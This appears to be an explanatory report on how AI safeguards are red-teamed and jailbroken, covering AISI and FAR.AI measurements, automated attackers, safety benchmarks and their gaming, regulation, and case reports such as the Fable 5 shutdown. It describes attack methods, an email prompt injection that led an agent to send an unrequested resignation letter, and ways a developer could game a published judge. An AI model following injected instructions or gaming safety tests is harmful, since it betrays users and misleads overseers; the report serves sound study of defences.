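AISI measures a guardrail by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government announced a 40-fold rise in this time, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the details. Testers tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took them 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second.

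The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours covered inventing a new attack, so part of the rise reflects the lack of a ready-made method for the second system. The first attack may have taken its original inventor much longer than 10 minutes. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that public information can save an attacker time. It also suggests that a developer can remove that advantage by blocking methods that are already public.

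AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to find the jailbreak. But if the person who finds it shares it publicly, everyone else can use it in minutes until the developer responds.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. AISI needed only about six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the time evidently did not keep growing 40-fold every six months. Even that comparison is loose, because the systems and the types of request differed.

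AISI attributes the progress to companies' effort rather than to more intelligent models. In a competition it ran with Gray Swan, a standard measure of a model's ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot.

Safeguards often look much stronger in developers' own tests than in the jailbreaks that appear online soon after a release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies explained how both can be accurate. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the company had put most of its effort into biology. The company's system card, the report that accompanies a release, could accurately describe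 strong protection against help with biological weapons on the same day that a user posted a real example of the model giving a harmful answer on another subject.

A system card and a screenshot of a jailbreak may also reflect different definitions of a jailbreak. AISI looks for a method that would help someone through a long harmful process, with accurate answers at each step, whereas a screenshot may show only one bad answer. That answer may be a real failure, but it is weak evidence about the protection described in the system card, and the system card is weak evidence about requests that the developer did not test.

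The time needed to break a model also varies by company. Davies said the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. AISI could compare them because the same team attacked both, but a customer reading two system cards usually can't. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI.

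### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 to provide such a comparison. It ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each.

The researchers collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, along with a few of their own. Some carry the harmful request, and others make an existing attack more effective. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so they tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red teamer chose. They rarely copied public prompts word for word, because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared ones. The ideas behind those prompts still worked after the researchers adapted them.

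The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per category. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it reached FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on the full set in at least one category.

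| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. The more combinations fail, the rarer a working one is likely to be and the more an attacker should expect to spend to find one. The real cost could be far higher, or infinite if no combination in the collection works.

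Expertise made a large difference. For Grok, 6 per cent of random combinations were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in the same categories, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, and doing so would probably have uncovered more.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstated one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every category. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one category, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one. Even the expert's combinations included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, compared with ten for its predecessor. xAI had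 apparently improved its biology protection, but Grok 4.5 did no better than the older model in any other category.

The automated graders probably missed some successful attacks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fall below the threshold. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not change the ranking. The size of the gap makes this plausible, but the two strongest models produced so few successes that it is hard to know how often the graders missed one.

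The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The graders judged whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or how much it would help someone cause harm.

The largest limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which were the most effective in the experiments on published defences. Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible. FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks protections that competitors already use, but passing shows only that the model resists the combinations tested.

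More recent results also show large differences between models. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt, which may run over several messages, will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. The index that Artificial Analysis launched in December combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common jailbreak techniques. Neither the Gray Swan figures nor the index measures how long a skilled attacker would need.

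### Automated red teaming inside the companies

If an outsider can run the search for $58, a company could afford to run it before every release. Timm and colleagues say that their method could generate millions of attacks for developers to train against, and that weaknesses found so easily should also be easy to fix. If they are right, the cheap jailbreaks on the leaderboard are due more to how little some companies had tested than to the limits of red teaming.

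OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both described continuous automated red teaming, mainly for prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI explained how it tests the agent in its Atlas web browser. It trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding the model for successful injections. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulation, examine how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack. In one demonstration, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send a resignation letter the user had not asked for. OpenAI used the successful attacks to retrain the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it.

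OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot, so it learns more from each failed attack than an outside attacker would. OpenAI also has far more computing power than most criminals and can fix a weakness before anyone else knows about it. But it still expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years, and compares it to online fraud, which nobody expects to eliminate.

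Google DeepMind published a similar account of Gemini in 2025. Its automated attackers kept revising their injections, and several defences that had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against the revised ones. The company then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections its attackers had found. Gemini became better at ignoring hidden instructions without losing much of its ability to do ordinary tasks.

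Independent tests suggest this training has limits. The automated attacker that Nasr and colleagues used still succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Google DeepMind's red teaming may have made those attacks slower or more expensive, but a success rate measured after hundreds of tries would not show this.

Automated attackers may also keep finding the same kinds of weakness. Rewarding an attacking model for success encourages it to repeat whatever works, and a human may think of something it never tries. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively found attacks that the program missed. Models have improved since then, but a developer that used only automated attackers would be assuming that its opponents search in the same way.

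### Objections to relying on red teaming

The most common objection to red teaming is that it can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. For example, a universal jailbreak was reported for GPT-5.6 Sol days after it passed FAR.AI's test. Testing can still show a developer how much work an attack takes, but a failed search is informative about this only if people know who searched, for how long and with what tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of expert work is much stronger evidence that one is hard to find than finding none in an afternoon.

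Critics also object that red teamers look where they are told to look. Anthropic's participants worked from a list of questions about weapons, and the large increase in jailbreaking time that AISI reported was for biological misuse. Developers can defend this focus because a biological weapon could do much more harm than an abusive message. AISI adds that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to protect without making the model less helpful. But this focus leaves other subjects exposed, as the 10-minute jailbreaks show, and attackers can target those.

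Independent testers can cover some of the gaps. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes tests in which many leading models agreed, without a jailbreak, to try to persuade simulated users on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem, and the rate of such attempts fell sharply in later versions of their models, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. This does not prove that the disclosure caused the change, since the companies may already have been working on the problem.

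Unequal access is a harder problem. AISI has worked closely with leading companies for two years, finding vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Most independent researchers can use only the public product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. A public demonstration like Anthropic's lets many more people take part, but only for a short time and on questions the company has chosen.

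Companies also differ in how much red teaming they do and how they act on it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. That work protects the companies that did it, but an attacker refused by one model can try another. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems still delay misuse, giving governments and other defenders time to prepare before equally capable models become cheap. The delay will be short, though, if a weakly protected model is nearly as capable, and both models that failed FAR.AI's test were their companies' flagships.

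## Repeated testing and why a passed safety test does not last

Red teamers and benchmark builders test one version of a system, over a limited period, with the attacks they know about. Their results can go out of date when people invent new attacks, the developer changes the model or its guardrails, users start using the system in new ways, or developers learn about the test and train against it. How long a result lasts also depends on what the test measured, and even a careful test involves many choices.

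### The Resilience Gap

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, compares eight open-weight models, from Google's small Gemma 3N to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The testers chose 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 subjects. They sent each request to every model in plain form, then again after transforming it with known jailbreak techniques. They ran twelve attacks but analysed eleven, because the automated judge could not assess one of them properly. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave usable help with the harm or treated the harm as acceptable.

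The main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the percentage of safe answers to plain requests minus the percentage of safe answers under attack. Across all eight models, the calculation is

88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

The gap measures how much safety a model loses under attack, not how safe it is. A model that fell from 60 to 58 per cent safe answers would have a gap of only two points but would be much less safe than one that fell from 99 to 90 per cent.

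The average gap also differed greatly between small and large models. It was about 21 points for the three small models, which implies that it was roughly zero for the five large ones. With only eight models, this is weak evidence that size itself causes the difference.

| Subject | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
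| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven subjects | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violence and weapons, and they lost the most protection on those subjects. A test that used only plain requests would therefore be most misleading about some of the most dangerous subjects. The plain-request figures come from small samples. Eight models each answered 24 requests per subject, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56 per cent for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. The true rate could easily be 4 per cent, but the gap would still be more than 12 points.

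Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave a higher proportion of safe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have refused prompts that looked like jailbreaks, regardless of content, or failed to interpret disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to interpret disguised answers. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chance may also have contributed, since each model answered only 264 plain requests, which gives a rate near 11 per cent a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way.

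How long the protection will last depends on the explanation. A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak is protected until attackers find a form it does not recognise. A model that did not understand the request may comply once its developer makes it more capable. If the judge missed harmful answers, the model was already less safe than the test result suggested.

The judge's errors also affect the other results. On 859 human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The second rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag 37.9 per cent of even a perfectly safe model's answers, and the reported unsafe rates were only 11 and 19 per cent. The labelled answers all came from jailbreak attempts and were probably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error in the published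 figures is unknown.

MLCommons grades models relative to a reference model, which cancels any error that affects all models equally but not one that differs between plain and disguised requests. For example, if the judge wrongly flagged 3 per cent of safe answers to plain requests and 8 per cent of safe answers to disguised ones, that would add about four points to the gap between the two results.

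### New attacks, new versions and new uses

The MLCommons testers use only known techniques, so a good score is weak evidence that a system will resist later attacks. These can appear quickly. AISI developed its automated attack on the best-defended systems only a month after Anthropic reported the clean result for its newest classifiers.

Old attacks also become less effective, which can make a fixed test easier to pass each year. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried "Do Anything Now" prompts on ten newer models and succeeded 27 per cent of the time. In 2023, the best prompts of this kind had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the MLCommons testers also could not always reproduce the success rates originally reported for attacks, partly because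 the original papers had tested older models. A model that resists old attacks may be no better protected against current ones.

MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, plans to review its classification of attacks periodically as new ones emerge. It also warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on particular kinds of attack. Testers who add a new kind of attack therefore have to check the judge again, or they may record successful attacks as failures.

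A test result can also become outdated when the developer changes the system. Few studies repeat exactly the same test on successive versions of a chatbot, but two examples come close. The November 2023 ChatGPT update stopped most of Shen and colleagues' jailbreak prompts from working reliably. Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks better than its predecessor, but only in biology. In both cases the new version was safer in some respects, and the old result was no longer accurate.

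Updates can weaken protection too. A developer may deliberately loosen a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Protection may also disappear by accident when a model becomes more capable. In the MLCommons results, attacks that encoded the request succeeded much less often than role-playing attacks, which produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time. The testers suggest that some models may not have understood the encoded requests. If so, an upgrade that improved their understanding could make those attacks work, even if the developer did not change the guardrails.

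Comparing different editions of a benchmark does not solve the problem. The average gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in the MLCommons draft of October 2025 to 7.57 in the edition a year later. But the testers had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so the fall is not evidence that models became safer. The average for the three small models in the later edition was close to the earlier 19.8 points.

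Even repeating a test can be difficult. MLCommons selected ten models for the 2026 edition but lost two because the company hosting them changed which models it offered. Testers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but usually not of a company's private model. They can still save the private model's answers and have a new judge score the old and new answers together.

The third reason is that people use models in ways the test did not cover. In *AILuminate Security*, the report on the draft benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) note that the underlying safety test uses single exchanges in English and does not fully capture long conversations or other languages. They recommend treating these gaps as reasons to test again. The 2026 edition also leaves out long conversations, images and models that use tools.

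A model that can use tools may act on a harmful request as well as answer it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and that some of them worked throughout long tasks the model carried out as an agent. A test of single answers could not have shown whether a jailbreak would last through such a task.

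The evidence that longer conversations are more dangerous in themselves is weaker. In the best-performing test sets that Zhang and colleagues built, 82 per cent of single-message attacks and 78 per cent of multi-message attacks succeeded. But the two sets used different attacks, so a model that resists one set may not resist the other. The argument for retesting in new languages is mostly indirect. A capable model may understand a language that its safety classifier does not, which is a good reason to test again before launching in a new country.

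### When developers have seen the test

A published test can lose its value even if attackers and users stay the same. A model trained on the test's questions learns to refuse those requests but may still answer similar ones.

Publishing the automated judge also lets a developer run every answer through it and replace any it marks as unsafe before the user sees them. The system would then get a perfect score, even if it still showed users unsafe answers that the judge had wrongly marked as safe.

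*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against problems like these. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people and 196 ways to reduce the risk. It calculates the risk of each problem by multiplying severity by likelihood, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, giving a risk of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent, which lowers the risk to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The benchmark earns the reduction of 0.56 as points.

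BenchRisk converts these points into scores out of 100 for five qualities, including longevity, or how well a benchmark should keep its value over time. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less for longevity, including six that scored zero. The highest scores were 75 for AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, and 52 for the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test used in competitions. McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the low scores to the benchmarks' purpose. Many of the benchmarks were never meant to guide product release decisions, and academics are under pressure to publish their data so that others can reproduce the work.

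The scores are based on expert judgement, not on observing how quickly each test lost its value. When five reviewers scored one benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately. Some of the BenchRisk team had helped build AILuminate, which scored highest, although another benchmark with an author on the team scored zero for longevity. The team checked how fast models had improved on seven of the benchmarks and found the slowest progress on the private ARC-AGI test, but they acknowledge that seven is far too few to confirm the scores. The ranking is plausible largely because it favours secret tests, and it does not show how much longer a secret test will remain useful.

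When a test is kept private, outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair, find mistakes in the judge's decisions or use the same test on their own defences. Researchers may also make slower progress, because they cannot see which questions a model failed. MLCommons offers auditors controlled access, which reduces these problems, but everyone else has to trust the auditors.

Running a private test can also reveal it, because a company receives a copy of any question testers send to its chatbot. MLCommons left private models out of the 2026 edition partly for this reason, and partly because companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore does not cover ChatGPT or Claude, two of the most important chatbots to test.

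MLCommons took its 264 plain requests from a public practice set but kept the transformed versions private. If a developer had trained on the practice set, its model would refuse more of the plain requests but might do no better against the transformed versions. That would make the Resilience Gap too large. MLCommons plans to draw the requests from its private set in future, which would remove this bias.

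Another solution is to replace the attacks in a test regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* describes JBDistill, software that can generate a new set of attacks with little human work. Testers use the same attacks on every model in a given round, so the comparison is fair, and they can publish an old set once they have a new one.

A renewed set of prompts is useful only if it ranks models in much the same order as the old one. Zhang and colleagues generated a second set that contained none of the original prompts and compared how the two sets ranked ten models. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.82. This means the two sets ranked only four of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. The renewed test is therefore reliable for finding clear differences in safety between models, but less reliable for finding small ones.

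Some of that instability may come from the strength of the attacks. When most of the prompts in a set defeat most models, the models' scores are close together and a few answers can change their ranking. Testers can choose prompts that separate the models better, but those prompts defeat fewer models.

Each new JBDistill test set has new wording but draws on existing attack methods, so a developer could train against those methods and do well on every future set. Testers can add newly published methods, but somebody has to invent them first. Zhang and colleagues say that their system does not replace red teaming.

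### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make a large number of attempts, *n*, to break a system, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that would produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Anthropic's final trial found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/198,000, or about 0.0015 per cent, which is one success in 66,000 attempts. At that rate, one person typing would be very unlikely to succeed, but an automated attacker that made 66,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

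The limit applies only to what the testers counted as a success. The same trial found one serious weakness that fell short of a universal jailbreak. The equivalent upper limit for an outcome that occurred once in 198,000 attempts is about 0.0024 per cent.

The calculation also overstates the amount of testing, because the attempts were not independent. Red teamers often try many versions of one idea, and if the idea cannot work, the hundredth version adds little information. If the 198,000 attempts contained only 500 different ideas, and the versions of each idea either all worked or all failed, the upper limit would be 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, per idea. A universal jailbreak also has to work on all eight test questions, so testers need several attempts to find out whether they have one.

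The other assumption, that every attempt has the same chance of success, fails when the attacker learns. With a fixed chance of 0.0015 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 1.5 per cent. If the attacker starts with the same chance but learns enough to double it after every hundred attempts, each of the last hundred attempts has a 0.77 per cent chance, and the chance of at least one success in the thousand rises to about 78 per cent. The doubling is invented, but the AI attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiments did improve over successive rounds.

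Anthropic's red teamers could learn too, so their failure is stronger evidence than 198,000 prompts chosen at random would have been. But their learning stopped when the trial ended. Later attackers can start with everything published since, including any account of what the red teamers tried. Once somebody shares a working jailbreak, the next person's chance of success on the first attempt may be close to 100 per cent, and the earlier limit no longer applies.

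### Laws and codes that require repeated checks

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional and that they can demonstrate compliance by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

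The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix to the code that also requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do. The methods must match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and how the company expects customers to use it. That standard rises as attackers improve, so a method that satisfies the code one year may not satisfy it the next.

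The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act counts a developer as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California and New York also require frameworks and reports on new models, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide to the Act, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

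| Source | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, if the company signs | Evaluate the model and check its safeguards | Throughout the model's life |
| Illinois | Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Illinois | Review its safety framework | At least once a year |
| Illinois | Pay for an independent audit of compliance | Every year from 2028 |

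The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the Act and examines its internal controls, but does not run jailbreak tests. The audit could still make companies repeat their own tests, because the Act requires them to follow their frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to retest its guardrails every three months would have to do so or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, a company can avoid this obligation by promising less in its framework.

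Developers also decide, under criteria in their own frameworks, when they have modified a model enough to need a new report. Retraining a separate safety classifier might not qualify, even if it changed what users could get from the system. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would probably not cover a jailbreak that helped thousands of people commit small frauds.

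Annual testing is slow compared with the pace of attacks. If a new jailbreak appears at a random point in the year and testers know to look for it, they will find it after an average of six months with yearly tests, or about two weeks with monthly tests. Outside reports and account monitoring may reveal it sooner.

Testing after something changes is more useful than testing only on a schedule. Goel and colleagues propose that companies test a model again when they update it, when it enters a new field and when a new class of attack appears. They fit this into ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Before release, a company would set the largest Resilience Gap it would accept for each subject. It would also decide in advance which later results would make it reassess the model or return to an earlier version. Companies would still need regular tests, because they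 may not know about a new attack or may underestimate the effect of an update.

### The case for testing before release

A failed safety test is conclusive, unlike a passed one. This is the best argument for testing before release, though a developer might reasonably ask whether it is worth the delay if a pass can become outdated within weeks.

AISI often needed only hours to develop its universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, for example, according to the system card OpenAI published at launch on 9 July 2026. AISI's privileged access before release gave OpenAI information that FAR.AI's cheaper outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol missed. The finding did not prevent the launch, so its value depended on what OpenAI did with it.

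Timing matters most for open-weight models, because only a test before release lets the developer fix problems in every copy. The developer of a hosted model can fix it later, but people may already have misused it by then.

Early tests also make later ones easier to interpret. If a guardrail fails six months after release, the developer needs an earlier result to tell whether an update weakened it or it was always vulnerable to that attack. The comparison works best if the developer has kept the original questions, settings and answers.

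Customers may wrongly treat a passed test as a lasting guarantee. Cancelling the test would remove the false reassurance but leave easy weaknesses for attackers to find first. A developer could instead publish each result with the version and dates of the test, the uses it covered and the changes that would require a new test.

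## Case reports of jailbreaks and who was told about them

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to break its guardrails. By Friday night Anthropic had switched the model off, after Amazon reported a jailbreak to the White House and the government imposed export controls. This is one of the few jailbreaks with a public record from discovery to repair. Three other cases from 2025 and 2026 have partial records.

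### Claude Fable 5 and Amazon's report

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws in software if they reworded a request it had refused. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

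Amazon took its report to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a call to administration officials on Thursday evening, followed by calls from at least five other companies that night and the next morning. Coordinated disclosure normally starts with the developer, but it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*. Amazon may not have acted on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

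Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

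The two sides disagree about whether any of this was necessary. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's version, which the White House adviser David Sacks posted on X the next day. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

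In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all the leading developers from releasing new models. The repair took more than two weeks, so a 90-minute deadline left Anthropic no real choice except to switch the model off or refuse. It could still have offered to suspend Fable while it worked on a fix, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order.

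Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak had exposed. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's results would have been of little use to an attacker. It only partly answers the government's concern that someone might use the same technique to reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but the company was judging its own product.

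Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government, read the report at Anthropic's request and agreed with the company. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that several other models could review code in a similar way, so removing Fable mainly hurt defenders.

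The government may have had other reasons for acting. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes the concern behind the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence is unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the group did use the jailbreak, that would be the only reported misuse in these four cases.

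Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with the government, but the method soon became public. Moussouris described it in a blog post, and by 15 June Fortune had printed the exact wording. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would normally defeat the purpose of an embargo, but in this case it probably did little harm, because nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable at the time and other models would do the same work without a jailbreak.

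Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after Amazon's call to the White House, with a retrained classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

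Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. By Anthropic's figures, she was wrong about the specific technique, but the new classifier does flag more harmless coding requests, as she feared. Anthropic has not said how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth the extra false alarms. Flagged requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal.

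The shutdown did more harm. Fable was offline for about 18 days, roughly five times as long as it had been available before. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a warning about depending on American AI companies.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

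Apart from the unconfirmed Chinese access, all the known harm came from the response to the jailbreak. Supporters of the order could reply that it worked, since there would be no evidence of an attack it prevented. But the government decided quickly and with little outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

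### A claim about the same model on X

Besides Amazon's jailbreak, people reported another in Fable's first week. Shortly after the release, a well-known chatbot jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past Fable's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

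Pliny disclosed the jailbreak to everyone at once, in a post that included screenshots and what Pliny said was Fable's system prompt. Anthropic generally publishes its system prompts, so attackers would probably have learned little from even a genuine copy that they could not soon have read anyway.

Anthropic responded within days. It argued that Pliny had bypassed only the model's own refusals. After examining the examples, it said that Fable had not written some of them and that the rest contained general information that was already public. It also searched recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

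Fable automatically routes requests on sensitive subjects to Opus 4.8, which may explain why some of the answers came from another model. If so, Pliny mistook a safeguard for a successful jailbreak. But screenshots omit too much to settle the question, and SecurityWeek describes no independent test of either side's claims. The only recorded loss is the time Anthropic spent on its review.

### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

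AISI told OpenAI about the jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 Sol before the public could use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

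The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable on public tests of hacking skill. In separate tests by AISI, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for its predecessor. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. OpenAI notes that, in its own tests, Sol did not produce a complete working attack on well-defended software.

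AISI's testers knew much more than an ordinary attacker would. They had the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, could read the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. In the experiments on Persona Guardrail, the exact list of permitted requests helped attackers more than any other detail. An outsider would therefore probably need longer than a few hours, though nobody has measured how much longer.

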